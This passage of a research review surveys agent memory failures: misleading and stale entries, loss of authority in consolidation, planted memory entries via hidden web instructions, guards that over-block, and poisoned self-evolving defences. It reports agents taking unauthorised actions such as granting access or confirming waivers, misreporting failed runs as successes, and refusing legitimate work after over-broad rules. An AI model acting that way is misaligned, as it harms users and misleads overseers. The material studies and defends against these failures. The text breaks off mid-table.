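Successful past runs may also mislead an agent if they use an outdated command format. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 134 simulated household tasks. Qwen2.5-14B completed 72.4% of them without retrieved memories, but only 20.1% when the program added ten successful past runs to its prompt. Some commands in those runs were in an earlier format. When the researchers converted the 19 affected lines, out of 877, to the current format, success rose to 82.1%. Prompt length was not the main problem, because cutting the old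 runs to about an eighth of their length without converting the commands raised success from 20.1% to only 23.1%. With runs collected in the current format, success was 79.9%. The failures here were limited to simulated tasks, but a wrong command could do more harm if the agent controlled real equipment.

### Misleading entries among correct ones

*MemEvoBench* tests for memory misevolution, which Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) define as gradual drift in behaviour after repeated exposure to misleading information. It has 108 requests for advice in seven fields, such as health and finance, and 83 tasks that require tools, such as sending a document. Each comes with a memory store that mixes correct and misleading entries. The misleading entries are mostly accurate but leave out a warning or generalise too far. The agent answers three related requests in turn, and the program adds each answer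 to the store. In half of the runs, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and complains about caution.

From the agents' answers, Xie and colleagues identified several ways the entries did damage. In normalised violations, the entries describe a risky practice, such as driving in the emergency lane at rush hour, as common, and the agent treats it as acceptable. In success-only recall, the entries mention the gains from a risky investment but not the losses. Task-completion bias appears in the tool tasks, where the agent copies a past workflow to the end even if one step shares a password. The benchmark also includes a "persistent consent fallacy", in which the agent treats a user's one-time consent as permanent.

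The table shows the average share of unsafe answers in the third round for nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Defence | Advice | Advice, biased user | Tool tasks | Tool tasks, biased user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 85.5% | 84.3% | 90.1% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 54.5% | 69.6% | 83.4% | 87.0% |
| A tool for correcting entries | 35.4% | 49.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |

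For advice, biased feedback made the agents less safe over time. In the first round, before the feedback could have any effect, the rate was 76.2% in both conditions. The correction tool helped most, although for advice the agents could also check the entries with a web search. An answer counts as unsafe even if it only fails to warn about a risk, so these are not rates of harmful actions.

On requests for advice, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers 67.0% of the time in the first round with the misleading store and 27.3% without memory. On the tool tasks, however, the two Qwen models that were also tested without memory did about as badly without it as with it. Qwen3-32B's rate in the third round was 89.2% in both cases. By the definition above, this result gives no reason to call the stored workflows unsafe, because the models also mishandled the tasks without them.

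Some designs respond to such failures by storing rules against harmful actions, though these can then block safe ones.

### Retrieving risky content and acting on it

Al-Tawaha and colleagues split a memory-related violation into three parts. The store contains content that would be risky for a certain request (the precondition), the request causes the program to retrieve it (the trigger), and the agent uses it in a harmful way (the violation). Since every such violation requires risky content in the context, the overall rate is a product:

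*P*(violation) = *P*(risky content retrieved) × *P*(violation | risky content retrieved)

The harm condition for stale entries has the same form. An agent could have an overall rate of 10% because it retrieves risky content for half of its requests and misuses it in a fifth of those. Another could have the same rate because it retrieves risky content for only an eighth of its requests but misuses it in four fifths of those. Narrower retrieval would help the first agent more, while the second needs a model that misuses risky content less often.

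To find out whether the risk grows with the store, the researchers saved a copy of the store after every 200 messages and tested each copy with the same 40 harmless requests. Counting violations over time would not have isolated the effect of memory. On a real mailbox from the energy company Enron, violations accumulated even for an agent without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. In the tests, the researchers counted a violation only if the agent's answer was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and if the unsafe content matched a retrieved entry.

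The rate usually rose as the store grew. In simulated streams of about 4,000 messages for a medical practice and a university registrar, the rate reached about 30% to 50% for memory designs that search the whole store by meaning. It stayed mostly between 10% and 20% for a design that keeps only the most recent messages. Shuffling the messages changed the size of the effect for some designs but did not remove the trend, so the contents of the store mattered more than the order in which they arrived.

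A further test used OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms for agents that work on the user's own computer. The risky entry was the agent's own note on a routine job, and following it exposed login details. The researchers surrounded the note with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes on other work. Violations increased in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent ever flagged the problem. Because the risky note did not change, the increase probably came from the second factor, a greater willingness to act on it. GPT-5.4's violation rate levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw but reached 30% on SecLaw. With 20 test jobs, such differences reflect only a few cases.

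The percentages for the office assistants overstate everyday risk. Some of the 40 requests were chosen because an agent had failed on them in a pilot, although randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates. The automated judge also raised many false alarms. People who checked a sample agreed with only 81 of the 161 violations it had attributed to memory, and found none it had missed. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors don't depend on the size of the store and so can't create the trend. That is less certain for cases where the judge treated a person's own data as a leak, because a larger store contains more such data to retrieve.

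An old approval in memory can lead an agent to give a new one without authorisation. In the registrar's mail, a student reports a grade and asks for confirmation that a course requirement no longer applies. The agent retrieves an earlier approval, declares the waiver fully approved and reports that it has updated the student's records. In one such case, however, the agent gave the same unauthorised confirmation without memory, so the stored approval was not the cause there.

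### Limits that disappear in consolidation

Consolidation can turn harmless entries into an unsafe one. In another example from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, two emails offer severance pay of £15,000 to one employee and £25,000 to another. The program merges them into "Severance payments of £15K-£25K for European staff." When a third employee asks what to expect, the agent promises £20,000, which nobody has approved.

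A merged or shortened entry may also lose the source that limited its use. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this authority collapse. A user may tell an assistant "I live in Seattle", or the assistant may read in somebody else's report that the user lives there. Either can become the entry "The user lives in Seattle", but only the user's own statement authorises the assistant to change the address in the user's profile. The claim may be true in both cases. Let Π(*ℓ*) be the set of uses that the original source, with authority *ℓ*, permits, and let Π̂(*m*) be the set of uses that the stored entry *m* appears to permit. The entry has more authority than its source if

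Π̂(*m*) ⊈ Π(*ℓ*)

A source's authority depends on what the agent uses it for. For example, a calendar can show that the user is free on Tuesday at ten, but not that they want a meeting then.

The study used 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user states a claim, and in the other, the same claim comes only from a tool or the assistant. Seven models consolidated the conversations under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from products such as Mem0 and LangMem. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the remaining one stored none of the unauthorised claims. On average, 74.0% of the unauthorised claims were not stored, 17.8% were stored with too much authority, and 8.2% were stored with their limits intact. About two thirds of those that were stored had therefore lost the limit on their use.

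Zhan and colleagues then gave agents the claims in different forms, along with a request that required an action.

| Form of the entry | Acted without authority | Acted with authority |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim and its source, in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim with an authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim, source and label | 2.7% | 53.9% |
| Claim with the strictest label from the whole conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |

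When an entry held only the claim, the agents acted equally often with and without authority, because the entry was the same in both cases. Labels let them tell the cases apart. Giving every claim the strictest label also stopped unauthorised actions, but it stopped nearly all the legitimate ones too. In a complete system in which a model assigned the labels, unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, while authorised ones went from 139 to 140. Under the labelling rule, only a direct statement by the user could authorise an action. Such a label would not solve the problem of Dana's permission, which came from someone entitled to give it but later expired.

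Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested an expired permission of this sort. Early in a conversation, someone mentioned that Alice was an administrator, and her actual access later dropped to viewer. When the conversation included the change, both Mem0 and LangMem stored the lower level, and the agent granted none of 16 requests that it should have refused. When the change happened outside the conversation, both products kept a confident statement that Alice had been promoted, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

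The wording of an entry had a large effect. When the entry stated that Alice was an administrator, all five of the tested models wrongly granted 81% of requests. When the wording was "probably an admin", the rate fell to between 0% and 40%. Naming a user as the source made little difference for four of the five models. Consolidation tends to remove such cautious wording. In a related test, both products turned every hedged claim into a definite one.

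Adding an "unverified" tag afterwards worked unevenly, and an instruction to distrust the memory made the agents refer every request to a person, even when the entry was correct. Zhan and colleagues' authority labels worked better, perhaps because they were tied to permitted uses and the models were newer. In Kwon's test, giving the agent a staff directory to check restored correct decisions, but that directory was always right, and a real one may not be.

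A stored lesson can lose the conditions under which it applies, just as a claim can lose its source. "Skip the confirmation question on the test server" may become "Skip the confirmation question". *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that repeated consolidation can remove these conditions, so that the lesson interferes with neighbouring tasks. GPT-5.4 began to fail at puzzles that it had solved every time without memory. Summaries of the working context also lose constraints set by the user, and kept only 17% of them on average in tests cited by *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). Extracting the constraints in a separate step and keeping them unchanged preserved most of them.

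### Planted entries

Someone can also plant an unsafe entry on purpose, by getting the agent to read material that it then saves. The same definition applies, because an entry's effect doesn't depend on why it is there. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, running on the same model. On average, OpenClaw saved the planted content in 34% of attempts and HERMES in 67%. Saved content influenced a later session 17% of the time for OpenClaw and 65% for HERMES. About 5% of all attempts on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES succeeded at both stages.

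The difference comes largely from memory design. HERMES saves information more freely and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model chooses to. HERMES's features are meant to make an agent more useful on long tasks, but they also make a planted entry more likely to be saved and to reach the model. Filters that inspect incoming text offered partial protection. The best one caught 68% of the planted content with few false alarms, but only 43% of the planted content that read like an ordinary fact or record.

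Companies have already tried this on deployed assistants. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some had hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. The instructions were meant to make the user's assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 different instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures count attempts and don't measure how many assistants changed their recommendations. A user whose assistant saved such an entry would have little reason to look for it, because a biased recommendation looks much like an honest one.

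## Entries that block unsafe actions

Some stores also contain warnings against harmful actions. After the failed deployment of 12 May, for example, the deployment agent's store might gain the entry "Never skip the deploy script's confirmation question." If the agent would otherwise have skipped the question, this entry suppresses the action. A blocking entry *b* suppresses an action *a* in a situation *c* if

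*P*(*a* | *c*, *b* retrieved) < *P*(*a* | *c*, *b* not retrieved)

The action *a* may be harmful or safe. Sometimes the entry's reader is a guard, a separate model or program that inspects requests or actions and can stop them. In that case *a* counts as taken only if the guard lets it through.

As with unsafe entries, the model might behave the same way without the entry. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents whose prompts prohibited certain actions. The agents never deleted logs and waived a second login check in only 0.6% of trials. The study attributes these low rates to the models' training rather than to the prohibitions.

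### Advice and enforced rules

A blocking entry is advice if the program puts it in the model's context and lets the model decide. It is an enforced rule if something outside the model checks each action and can stop it. For example, a few lines of code could keep the agent from skipping the deploy script's confirmation question by rejecting any call to the script with the --yes option.

A model can ignore advice. In the same study, agents took a prohibited action in 12.9% of trials. Most of these cases came from one scenario, the deletion of backups, where the rate was 46.1%, compared with 4.6% across the other four. The advice did not reliably prevent the action, but how much it helped is unknown because the study did not include the same scenarios without the prohibition.

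The model cannot ignore a rule enforced in code, but the rule works only for the cases its author anticipated. The rule against --yes would miss a script that types "yes" automatically, and it would block a harmless use of the option on a test server. Many systems therefore combine enforced rules with prose policies in the prompt. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), one component writes only the prose policies, and another writes only the rules that intercept tool calls. The agent can't overrule a guard that is a language model either, but such a guard may misread an entry.

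### Two kinds of error

A missed block is a harmful action that the entry or guard should have stopped but did not. Over-blocking is stopping an action that was in fact safe. Each has its own rate:

missed-block rate = harmful actions let through / all harmful actions

over-blocking rate = safe actions stopped / all safe actions

Suppose the deployment agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 20 are harmful and 980 are safe. The table compares four invented guards.

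| Guard | Missed blocks | Over-blocking | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops nothing | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 980 (0%) | 98.0% |
| Stops everything | 0 of 20 (0%) | 980 of 980 (100%) | 2.0% |
| Stops every deletion | 2 of 20 (10%) | 196 of 980 (20%) | 80.2% |
| Stops deletions of data that has no backup | 4 of 20 (20%) | 49 of 980 (5%) | 94.7% |

The guard that stops everything ranks first on missed blocks, and the guard that does nothing ranks first on both over-blocking and the share of correct decisions, so a report needs more than one of these measures. The choice between the last two guards depends on how much worse a harmful deletion is than a needless stop. Because safe commands are so common, even a modest over-blocking rate can mean that most of the stopped commands are safe. The third guard stops 214 commands, of which 196 are safe.

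### Storing the allowed case with the forbidden one

An entry that describes only an attack does not help a guard handle harmless requests that resemble the attack. The guard in *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore learns from a harmful request paired with a harmless counterpart, and stores one record, or cell, for both. In one example, the harmful request is to find a doctoral student's website and email the student that their work is worthless. An attacker has disguised the request with a story about security research. The counterpart asks for a complimentary email to the same kind of student.

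| Field of the cell | Content, shortened |
|---|---|
| Attack strategy | Persuasion: the request poses as a research simulation |
| Harm sought | Discouraging people through personal attacks |
| Capability requested | Using tools to gather and spread harmful personal information |
| Surface cues | Talk of an "unrestricted execution agent"; never sufficient alone |
| Conditions for blocking | Research framing, plus hateful emails based on personal details |
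| Required evidence | A research project mentioned, and personal attacks requested |
| Allowed cases | Compliments and encouragement based on the same details |
| Safe-action condition | The request explicitly aims to compliment and encourage |
| Action context | A user's request leads to an email to a student |

After the guard has judged both requests, a model compares them with the cells that retrieval returned and chooses one of four operations:

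- It creates a cell if no retrieved cell covers the pattern.
- It updates a cell that covers the pattern imperfectly. If the guard let the harmful request through, the update strengthens the conditions for blocking. If the guard refused the harmless one, the update widens the allowed cases.
- It deletes a cell that misled the guard.
- It skips the change if a cell already covers the pattern well.

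In the email example, the guard correctly refused the harmful request, but the model still created a cell because no existing cell covered the pattern. Another model writes the cell's text, and ordinary code rejects malformed or duplicate cells. Updates and deletions leave no copy of the old cell for an auditor.

When a new request arrives, the program retrieves similar cells, a model discards those that don't apply, and the guard decides whether the agent may start the task. Choi and colleagues tested this on AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents that use tools, with 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless counterparts. The table gives averages over the original requests and versions disguised by six methods.

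| Guard | Harmful tasks let through | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 0.0% |
| TrustAgent | 5.3% | 79.1% |
| ShieldAgent | 18.9% | 53.1% |
| GuardAgent | 19.1% | 52.5% |
| AGrail | 39.8% | 30.0% |
| Membrane | 27.6% | 9.4% |

TrustAgent let through the fewest harmful tasks but refused four out of five harmless ones. Membrane refused far fewer harmless tasks but let through more than a quarter of the harmful ones, and 53.2% of those that used persuasion.

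A further test supports the pairing, which kept most of the protection that memory added and removed the extra refusals of harmless tasks. Without any memory, the guard let through 36.2% of harmful tasks and refused 14.3% of harmless ones. With cells that described only the attack, it let through 18.7% but refused 27.3%. Adding fields for allowed cases did not help by itself, and the guard refused 29.3% of harmless tasks. When paired harmless requests supplied the content of those fields, it refused 13.2% of harmless tasks and let through 22.3% of harmful ones.

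How often a guard blocks harmless requests also depends on the model and the test. The main results use Qwen3-8B. With the larger Qwen3-32B, the system refused 35% to 48% of harmless tasks, depending on the attack method. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts chosen because they look harmful, adding the memory reduced Qwen3-8B's refusals from 56.9% to 33.5%.

Retrieving fewer blocking entries can also limit over-blocking. The household agents in *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) keep each safety rule inactive until a description of the scene matches it exactly. This avoids a warning about a stove when the agent is making a bed, but a rule stays inactive if the description omits the hazard it covers.

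### Learning blocks from failed runs

*SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's safety system into four parts. The system prompt and a "safety memory" give advice in words, while a rule bank and a tool policy attach decisions, such as allow, warn or block, to stated conditions. A safety memory entry lists blocked and allowed cases, the runs it came from, a confidence value and a status. Each rule has fields for harmless exceptions and for the runs that support it, so an auditor can trace a block to its evidence.

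The system learns in rounds. A model examines failed runs, decides which part was responsible and proposes a small edit. The program then tests the edited system *H*′ against the current one, *H*, and keeps the edit only if safety *S* improves and usefulness *U* does not fall:

*S*(*H*′) > *S*(*H*) and *U*(*H*′) ≥ *U*(*H*)

This is a demanding test. Over 20 rounds, the program accepted nothing between round 5 and round 17.

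The change in round 17 shows that what the system learns to block depends on how the benchmark defines safety. A user had asked the agent to download the best note-taking app on their phone, and the agent searched the app store and tried to install one. The benchmark classifies this as unsafe, so the system learned to recommend apps and explain how to get them, but not to install them. A user who wanted the app installed might reasonably call that over-blocking.

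On 185 tasks not used for learning, attacks succeeded in 34.6% of runs without a defence, 8.6% with the system's initial version and 5.5% after learning. In the same three conditions but without an attack, the agent behaved unsafely in 42.9%, 25.7% and 19.8% of runs. Under attack, it completed 38.7%, 33.5% and 47.6% of tasks, so the initial version reduced task completion and learning raised it above the undefended level. Restoring the original safety memory had a larger effect than restoring any other part, raising successful attacks to 7.7% and lowering task completion to 40.7%. The learned advice therefore affected the results even though the model was free to ignore it.

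SHE practises repeatedly on the same 15 tasks. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead updates its safety system after each task in a stream and never returns to an earlier one. The system has five parts that a model can edit: a prompt, a memory, skills, permission lessons and a policy for interpreting the guard. The guard is a separate model, retrained on accumulated cases after the first 512 tasks. The prompt describes the stored material as "advisory context" that grants no new authorisation.

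In one run, a user reported power cuts in the "northern sector" of a city whose power grids were labelled only by number. The agent noted that it could not tell which grid the user meant, but sent a repair team to one and restored its power. Under the resulting memory entry, the agent should not change critical infrastructure while such an ambiguity remains. It should instead look for more information, ask the user, or offer a plan without carrying it out, so that it can still help with the request.

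The instructions for writing lessons also cover over-blocking. The model must not conclude that a block was wrong merely because the guard stopped something. If later feedback shows the block was unnecessary, the lesson may record when the action is appropriate, but not how to get around the guard.

The table shows results on 1,024 tasks, including SHE adapted to the same stream. The agent runs on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

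| Safety system | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 22.7% |
| Guard without learning | 28.1% | 26.8% |
| SHE | 24.1% | 63.9% |
| SafeCoEvo | 14.0% | 76.1% |

SafeCoEvo's evolved version did better than its initial version on new tasks involving attacks, but not on new tasks about general safety. On 200 attack tasks, unsafe outcomes fell from 20% to zero and task completion rose from 2% to 88%. On 100 general safety tasks, unsafe outcomes rose from 17% to 23% and completion fell from 73% to 68%. Differences of five or six tasks could be due to chance, but the results give no evidence that the lessons carried over to these tasks.

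Neither study reports how often its full system stopped a safe action. Task completion is only an indirect measure of this, because an agent can also fail for other reasons. Cheng and colleagues report both error rates for the guard alone. On ATBench, a collection of recorded agent runs, retraining the guard reduced the share of unsafe runs it missed from 27.2% to 24.5%, but raised the share of safe runs it flagged from 10.4% to 11.7%.

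### Acting only if every plausible interpretation is safe

Without storing a ban, a program can also decide before each action whether the evidence is good enough. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) keeps every interpretation of the evidence that is still plausible and lets the agent act only if the action is safe under all of them.

In their example, someone asks an agent to delete temporary files and send a note when it has finished. According to the agent's memory, the directory /work/run/latest is disposable and ops@example.org is the right recipient. The directory contains recent files, and nothing confirms the address. Three interpretations, which Akewar and Ranjan call worlds, fit this evidence:

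1. The directory is still temporary and the address is right. Deleting and sending are both safe.
2. Someone has repurposed the directory, and the path now leads to shared results. Deleting is unsafe, but sending is safe.
3. The address is outdated or an attacker planted it. Sending is unsafe.

Even if the first world is the most likely, the program can't safely delete while the second remains possible, or send while the third does. It looks for a quick, harmless check, or probe, that could eliminate them. Checking who owns the directory and whether the path links elsewhere can eliminate the second world, and looking up the address in a staff directory can eliminate the third. If the path does lead to shared results, the program withholds the deletion. If no check can settle the matter, it waits, refers the decision to a person, or abstains.

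Formally, let *W* be the set of plausible worlds and *U*(*a*) the worlds in *W* where action *a* is unsafe. The program permits *a* only if

*U*(*a*) = ∅

The program scores how poorly each possible world fits the evidence and drops those that score above a threshold, leaving the set of plausible worlds, *W*. It sets the threshold using past cases with known answers, so that *W* contains the true world with a probability of at least 1 − α. A permitted action is safe in every world in *W*, so it can be unsafe in reality only if *W* omits the true world. The probability of an unsafe action is therefore at most α. If the program fails to generate the true world with probability β, the limit rises to β + (1 − β)α.

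Akewar and Ranjan tested the method in a simulator with α = 5%, on 4,000 cases in each of ten repetitions.

| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the most plausible world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| One random check, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| SafeCommit, no checks | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
| SafeCommit, at most one check | 2.6% | 95.1% | 2.4% |
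| SafeCommit, at most two checks | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0.0% |

Without checks, SafeCommit abstained in more than half of the cases. Nearly all of these abstentions were unnecessary in hindsight, since with two checks it completed 97.4% of the tasks safely. One random check removed most of the harm, so SafeCommit's advantage over that simpler method is modest.

The simulator favours the method because each case has only three to six worlds, every check gives a correct yes-or-no answer, and a fixed table defines which actions are safe. In the main test, the true world is also always among those proposed. When Akewar and Ranjan left it out in about 10% of cases, unsafe actions rose to 10.1% and abstentions stayed at zero. The remaining worlds agreed with each other, so nothing triggered an abstention. A real agent would likewise delete the directory without abstaining if it never considered that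 someone may have repurposed it.

### How a wrong ban protects itself

Suppose the deployment agent's store contains the entry "Never run the log clean-up script, because it locks the customer table." An early version of the script did lock the table, but the current one does not. Such an entry could last indefinitely. The argument for this, which follows, is based on reasoning rather than experimental results.

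1. The ban is wrong, because running the script is now safe.
2. The agent obeys the ban, or a guard enforces it.
3. The script therefore never runs, and no outcome of running it enters the store.
4. The program revises an entry only when an outcome contradicts it.
5. The ban therefore stays.

A wrong permission is easier to discover than a wrong ban. If the store wrongly described the script as safe, the agent would sooner or later run it, and the locked table could reveal the mistake. A store that learns only from outcomes would therefore tend to lose wrong permissions and keep wrong bans. The problem gets worse if the program counts each uneventful day as evidence for the ban. With TEPA's formula, a ban with three supporting observations and no conflicts has an estimated validity of 4/5, or 80%. Counting 20 more uneventful days would raise this to 24/25, or 96%, although nobody has tested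 the ban.

The second premise can be false if the ban is only advice, since an agent can ignore it, run the script and produce the missing outcome. But relying on disobedience is a poor way to test bans, because the agent will also disobey the correct ones.

A better reply is to reject the fourth premise, because other evidence can also correct a ban. If the entry records where it came from, an auditor can find the version of the script that locked the table and compare it with the current one. But someone or something has to make that comparison, and agents often fail to recheck outdated bans.

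A dry run can supply evidence without the risk. The agent could run the script on a copy of the database or list the changes the script would make. Akewar and Ranjan include such dry runs among their probes. However, the guard must permit the dry run, and a copy with no customers connected may not show that the script locks them out of the table.

A reviewer can also reject a ban without testing the banned action. In Membrane's tests on live streams, a second model judges whether the guard should have allowed each harmless request, and the program can then update or delete the cell responsible. An engineer who knows the script could review the deployment agent's bans in the same way. The reviewer has to see which actions were stopped, so the program should record each one with the entry that stopped it. The reviewer may be wrong, and a cautious one could confirm a bad ban.

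### A defence that blocked legitimate work

A correctly identified attack can still lead to a wrong ban. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes SED, a system in which one model looks for harmful runs and another turns them into written rules for later tasks. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) showed that a single successful attack can make SED refuse legitimate work.

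In one test, hidden instructions in material that the agent read led it to make a change its user had not requested. The agent should have learned to refuse such changes when the request came from untrusted material. SED sometimes produced a broader rule against the change itself, so the agent also refused users who were entitled to request it. Across ten repetitions of five legitimate tasks, success fell from 100% to 36%, while success on unrelated tasks stayed at 100%. The original attack failed in all 60 further attempts, so a test of security alone would have missed the drop on legitimate tasks.

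The rule stayed in the store during later harmless use, as expected from the argument about wrong bans, but its effect weakened and success recovered to 60–65%. Noor and Jiang also found that SED can learn such rules without an attacker, because its judge sometimes misclassified legitimate but sensitive work as harmful. They did not measure how often this happens.

Two remedies raised success after the attack while keeping the protection against the original attack. In a separate batch, giving SED a matching harmless example when it wrote the rule raised success from 52% to 82%. Testing each new rule on automatically generated legitimate requests, and narrowing it if it was too broad, raised success to 88%. With a second model as the agent, the harmless example worked better, with 72% success against 60% for the test.

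The experiment covers one defence and a narrow set of tasks. Three newer models (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3) did not follow the hidden instructions, so SED had no harmful run to learn from. For the models that did follow them, better rules solved only part of the problem. In some runs, the agent refused legitimate users even though the rule contained the correct exception for them.

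## How outcomes are written back and what goes wrong

SED's overly broad rules began with an accurate observation of a real attack. The mistake came when a model turned that observation into a rule. Write-back has five steps, and an error in any of them can end up in the store. The table illustrates the steps with the deployment of 12 May, after which the deployment agent stored its tip about skipping the confirmation question.

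| Step | What the agent did | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Observe the result | Read the script's output, which contained no error | It did not look at the servers, which had crashed |
| Judge the result | Recorded a success | The deployment had failed |
| Assign the cause | Concluded that skipping the question did no harm | The question would have listed the crashed servers |
| Write the lesson | "Skip it with the --yes option" | No condition limits the advice |
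| Store the lesson | Appended the tip without a link to the run | Correcting the record of the run leaves the tip in place |

Later steps can fail even if the earlier ones go well. Even if the new servers had started normally and the record of a success were true, one success would not show that the question is a formality.

### Observing and judging the result

Agents often report success after a failed run, as they did in the calendar experiments of *Experience Rot*. An official checker can also mark a failed run as a success. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from WebArena, where the correct answer to some questions is "N/A" because no matching item exists. The agent took one action, noted that it still had to check the user's contributions, and stopped without giving an answer. The checker accepted the empty reply as a match for "N/A". If write-back stores this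 run as a good example, the agent may learn to stop early.

Hippo therefore prompts the agent's own model to reread each accepted run and judge whether the agent earned its success. This judge flagged 412 of 7,937 accepted runs (5.2%) as lucky, and 345 of those contained no final answer. Two people reviewed a sample. They reached a clear, shared verdict on 94 flagged runs and confirmed 86 of them as lucky. When Song and colleagues replaced the judge with plain success and failure labels, success rates fell by 1.8 to 8.5 percentage points across five websites. The labels also lacked the judge's explanations of failed runs, so lucky successes may explain only part of the drop.

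*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a reliable verdict on each attempt helps GPT-6-Astra control a simulated two-armed robot. The model rewrites its notes on the task after every attempt. It worked through 20 scenes of each of eight tasks twice, once with the official result after each attempt and once without.

| Task | Success with official results | Success without them |
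|---|---|---|
| Place utensils in a holder | 95% | 45% |
| Install a gear | 65% | 25% |
| Fruit task | 95% | 70% |
| Collect coffee beans | 50% | 35% |
| Place a dish | 100% | 100% |
| Load a dishwasher | 90% | 95% |
| Insert a peg | 65% | 90% |
| Tighten a nut | 30% | 60% |
| Average | 73.8% | 65.0% |

Withholding the results also lowered the mean score, which gives credit for partly completed tasks, from 84.4 to 77.8 out of 100. The success rate fell on only four of the eight tasks and rose on three. The researchers ran each task once per condition, and an early lesson can influence every later attempt, so the results for individual tasks are weak evidence.

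The agent could partly replace the missing verdicts with its own. On the last five scenes of four of the tasks, it succeeded 35% of the time with only a description of the task, 80% with notes written without official results, and 95% with notes written with them. Its own judgment therefore accounted for three quarters of the improvement. A robot's cameras show whether a dish is in the dishwasher, but an agent has much less evidence to judge by in a case like the deploy script, whose output did not show that the servers had crashed.

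An agent can correctly record that a run succeeded without knowing why. In four of seven successful practice runs at placing a pen in a holder, the official success signal came while the robot was making a small late adjustment to a pen that already seemed to be in place. The agent wrote in its notes that this did not prove what had caused the success, but it still recommended such adjustments. With the notes, it succeeded in 5 of 20 test scenes, little better than the 3 of 20 without them.

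### Lessons from a chance failure

A sound decision can fail by chance. People tend to judge decisions by their results even so, which psychologists call outcome bias. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether a model that writes a lesson after a chance failure leads the agent to a worse decision next time. The experiment has four steps:

1. Each of 256 invented situations, or worlds, is a recurring job, such as exporting sales records, that either of two tools can do. A log lists 180 to 365 past runs of each tool. The better tool succeeded in 80% to 93% of them and the worse one in 50% to 70%.
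2. A scripted run uses one of the tools, and the experimenter assigns it a success or a temporary error.
3. A model reads the run and writes a lesson, following ReasoningBank's released instructions with two small changes.
4. A new session of the same model receives the log, the result of the scripted run and one memory entry, and chooses a tool for the next run.

In one example, one tool succeeded in 202 of 240 runs (84.2%) and the other in 145 of 240 (60.4%). One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate to 83.8%, which is almost no reason to switch. In every world, the better tool still has the higher success rate after any single further result.

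The memory entry was either the lesson from the scripted run, a lesson written as if it had ended the other way, an irrelevant fact, or a bare instruction to use the worse tool. Nakayashiki fixed the protocol in advance and collected 90,084 answers from 11 models. The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool with each of the first three kinds of entry.

| Scripted run | Lesson from that run | Lesson from the opposite result | Irrelevant entry |
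|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Better tool failed by chance | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Worse tool succeeded by luck | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The main measure compares how much a failure of the better tool changed the agents' choices with and without a lesson about it:

(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

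The lesson had this effect only when combined with a reported failure. When the scripted run had succeeded, agents that read the lesson from a failure chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. The study had no entry that repeated the failure without giving advice, so some of the effect may come from reading about the failure twice.

Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no such effect. This may be because ReasoningBank uses different instructions after a success and after a failure. After a failure, it prompts the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent this, which presupposes that the agent did something wrong. Nakayashiki did not test this explanation but cites a related result from *Phantom Guardrails* (2026). When their instructions presupposed failures, among other conditions, models in that paper added safeguards against failures that had never happened.

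In half of the worlds, the log contained a statement that failures were independent one-off events and that the next run had always started normally. The effect was 4.2 points in these worlds and 18.1 points in the others. Without that statement, an agent could reasonably treat the tool as still broken, so only the 4.2-point effect measures clear mistakes. The two halves also contain different worlds, so comparing them does not isolate the statement's effect.

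After a backup tool failed, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a sensible lesson saying that the agent should try the other tool in the same run. In the next session, the agent applied this advice to its first choice in a new run and picked the worse tool before anything had failed. It is unclear from the experiment whether the model stated the condition too loosely when it wrote the lesson or the agent ignored the condition when it read it.

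### Differences between models and two partial remedies

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. The first adds a note asking the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The second uses one instruction for both successes and failures, and lets the model write that nothing needs to change. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance.

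| Model | Standard lesson | Lesson with the note | Same instruction for both results | Irrelevant entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
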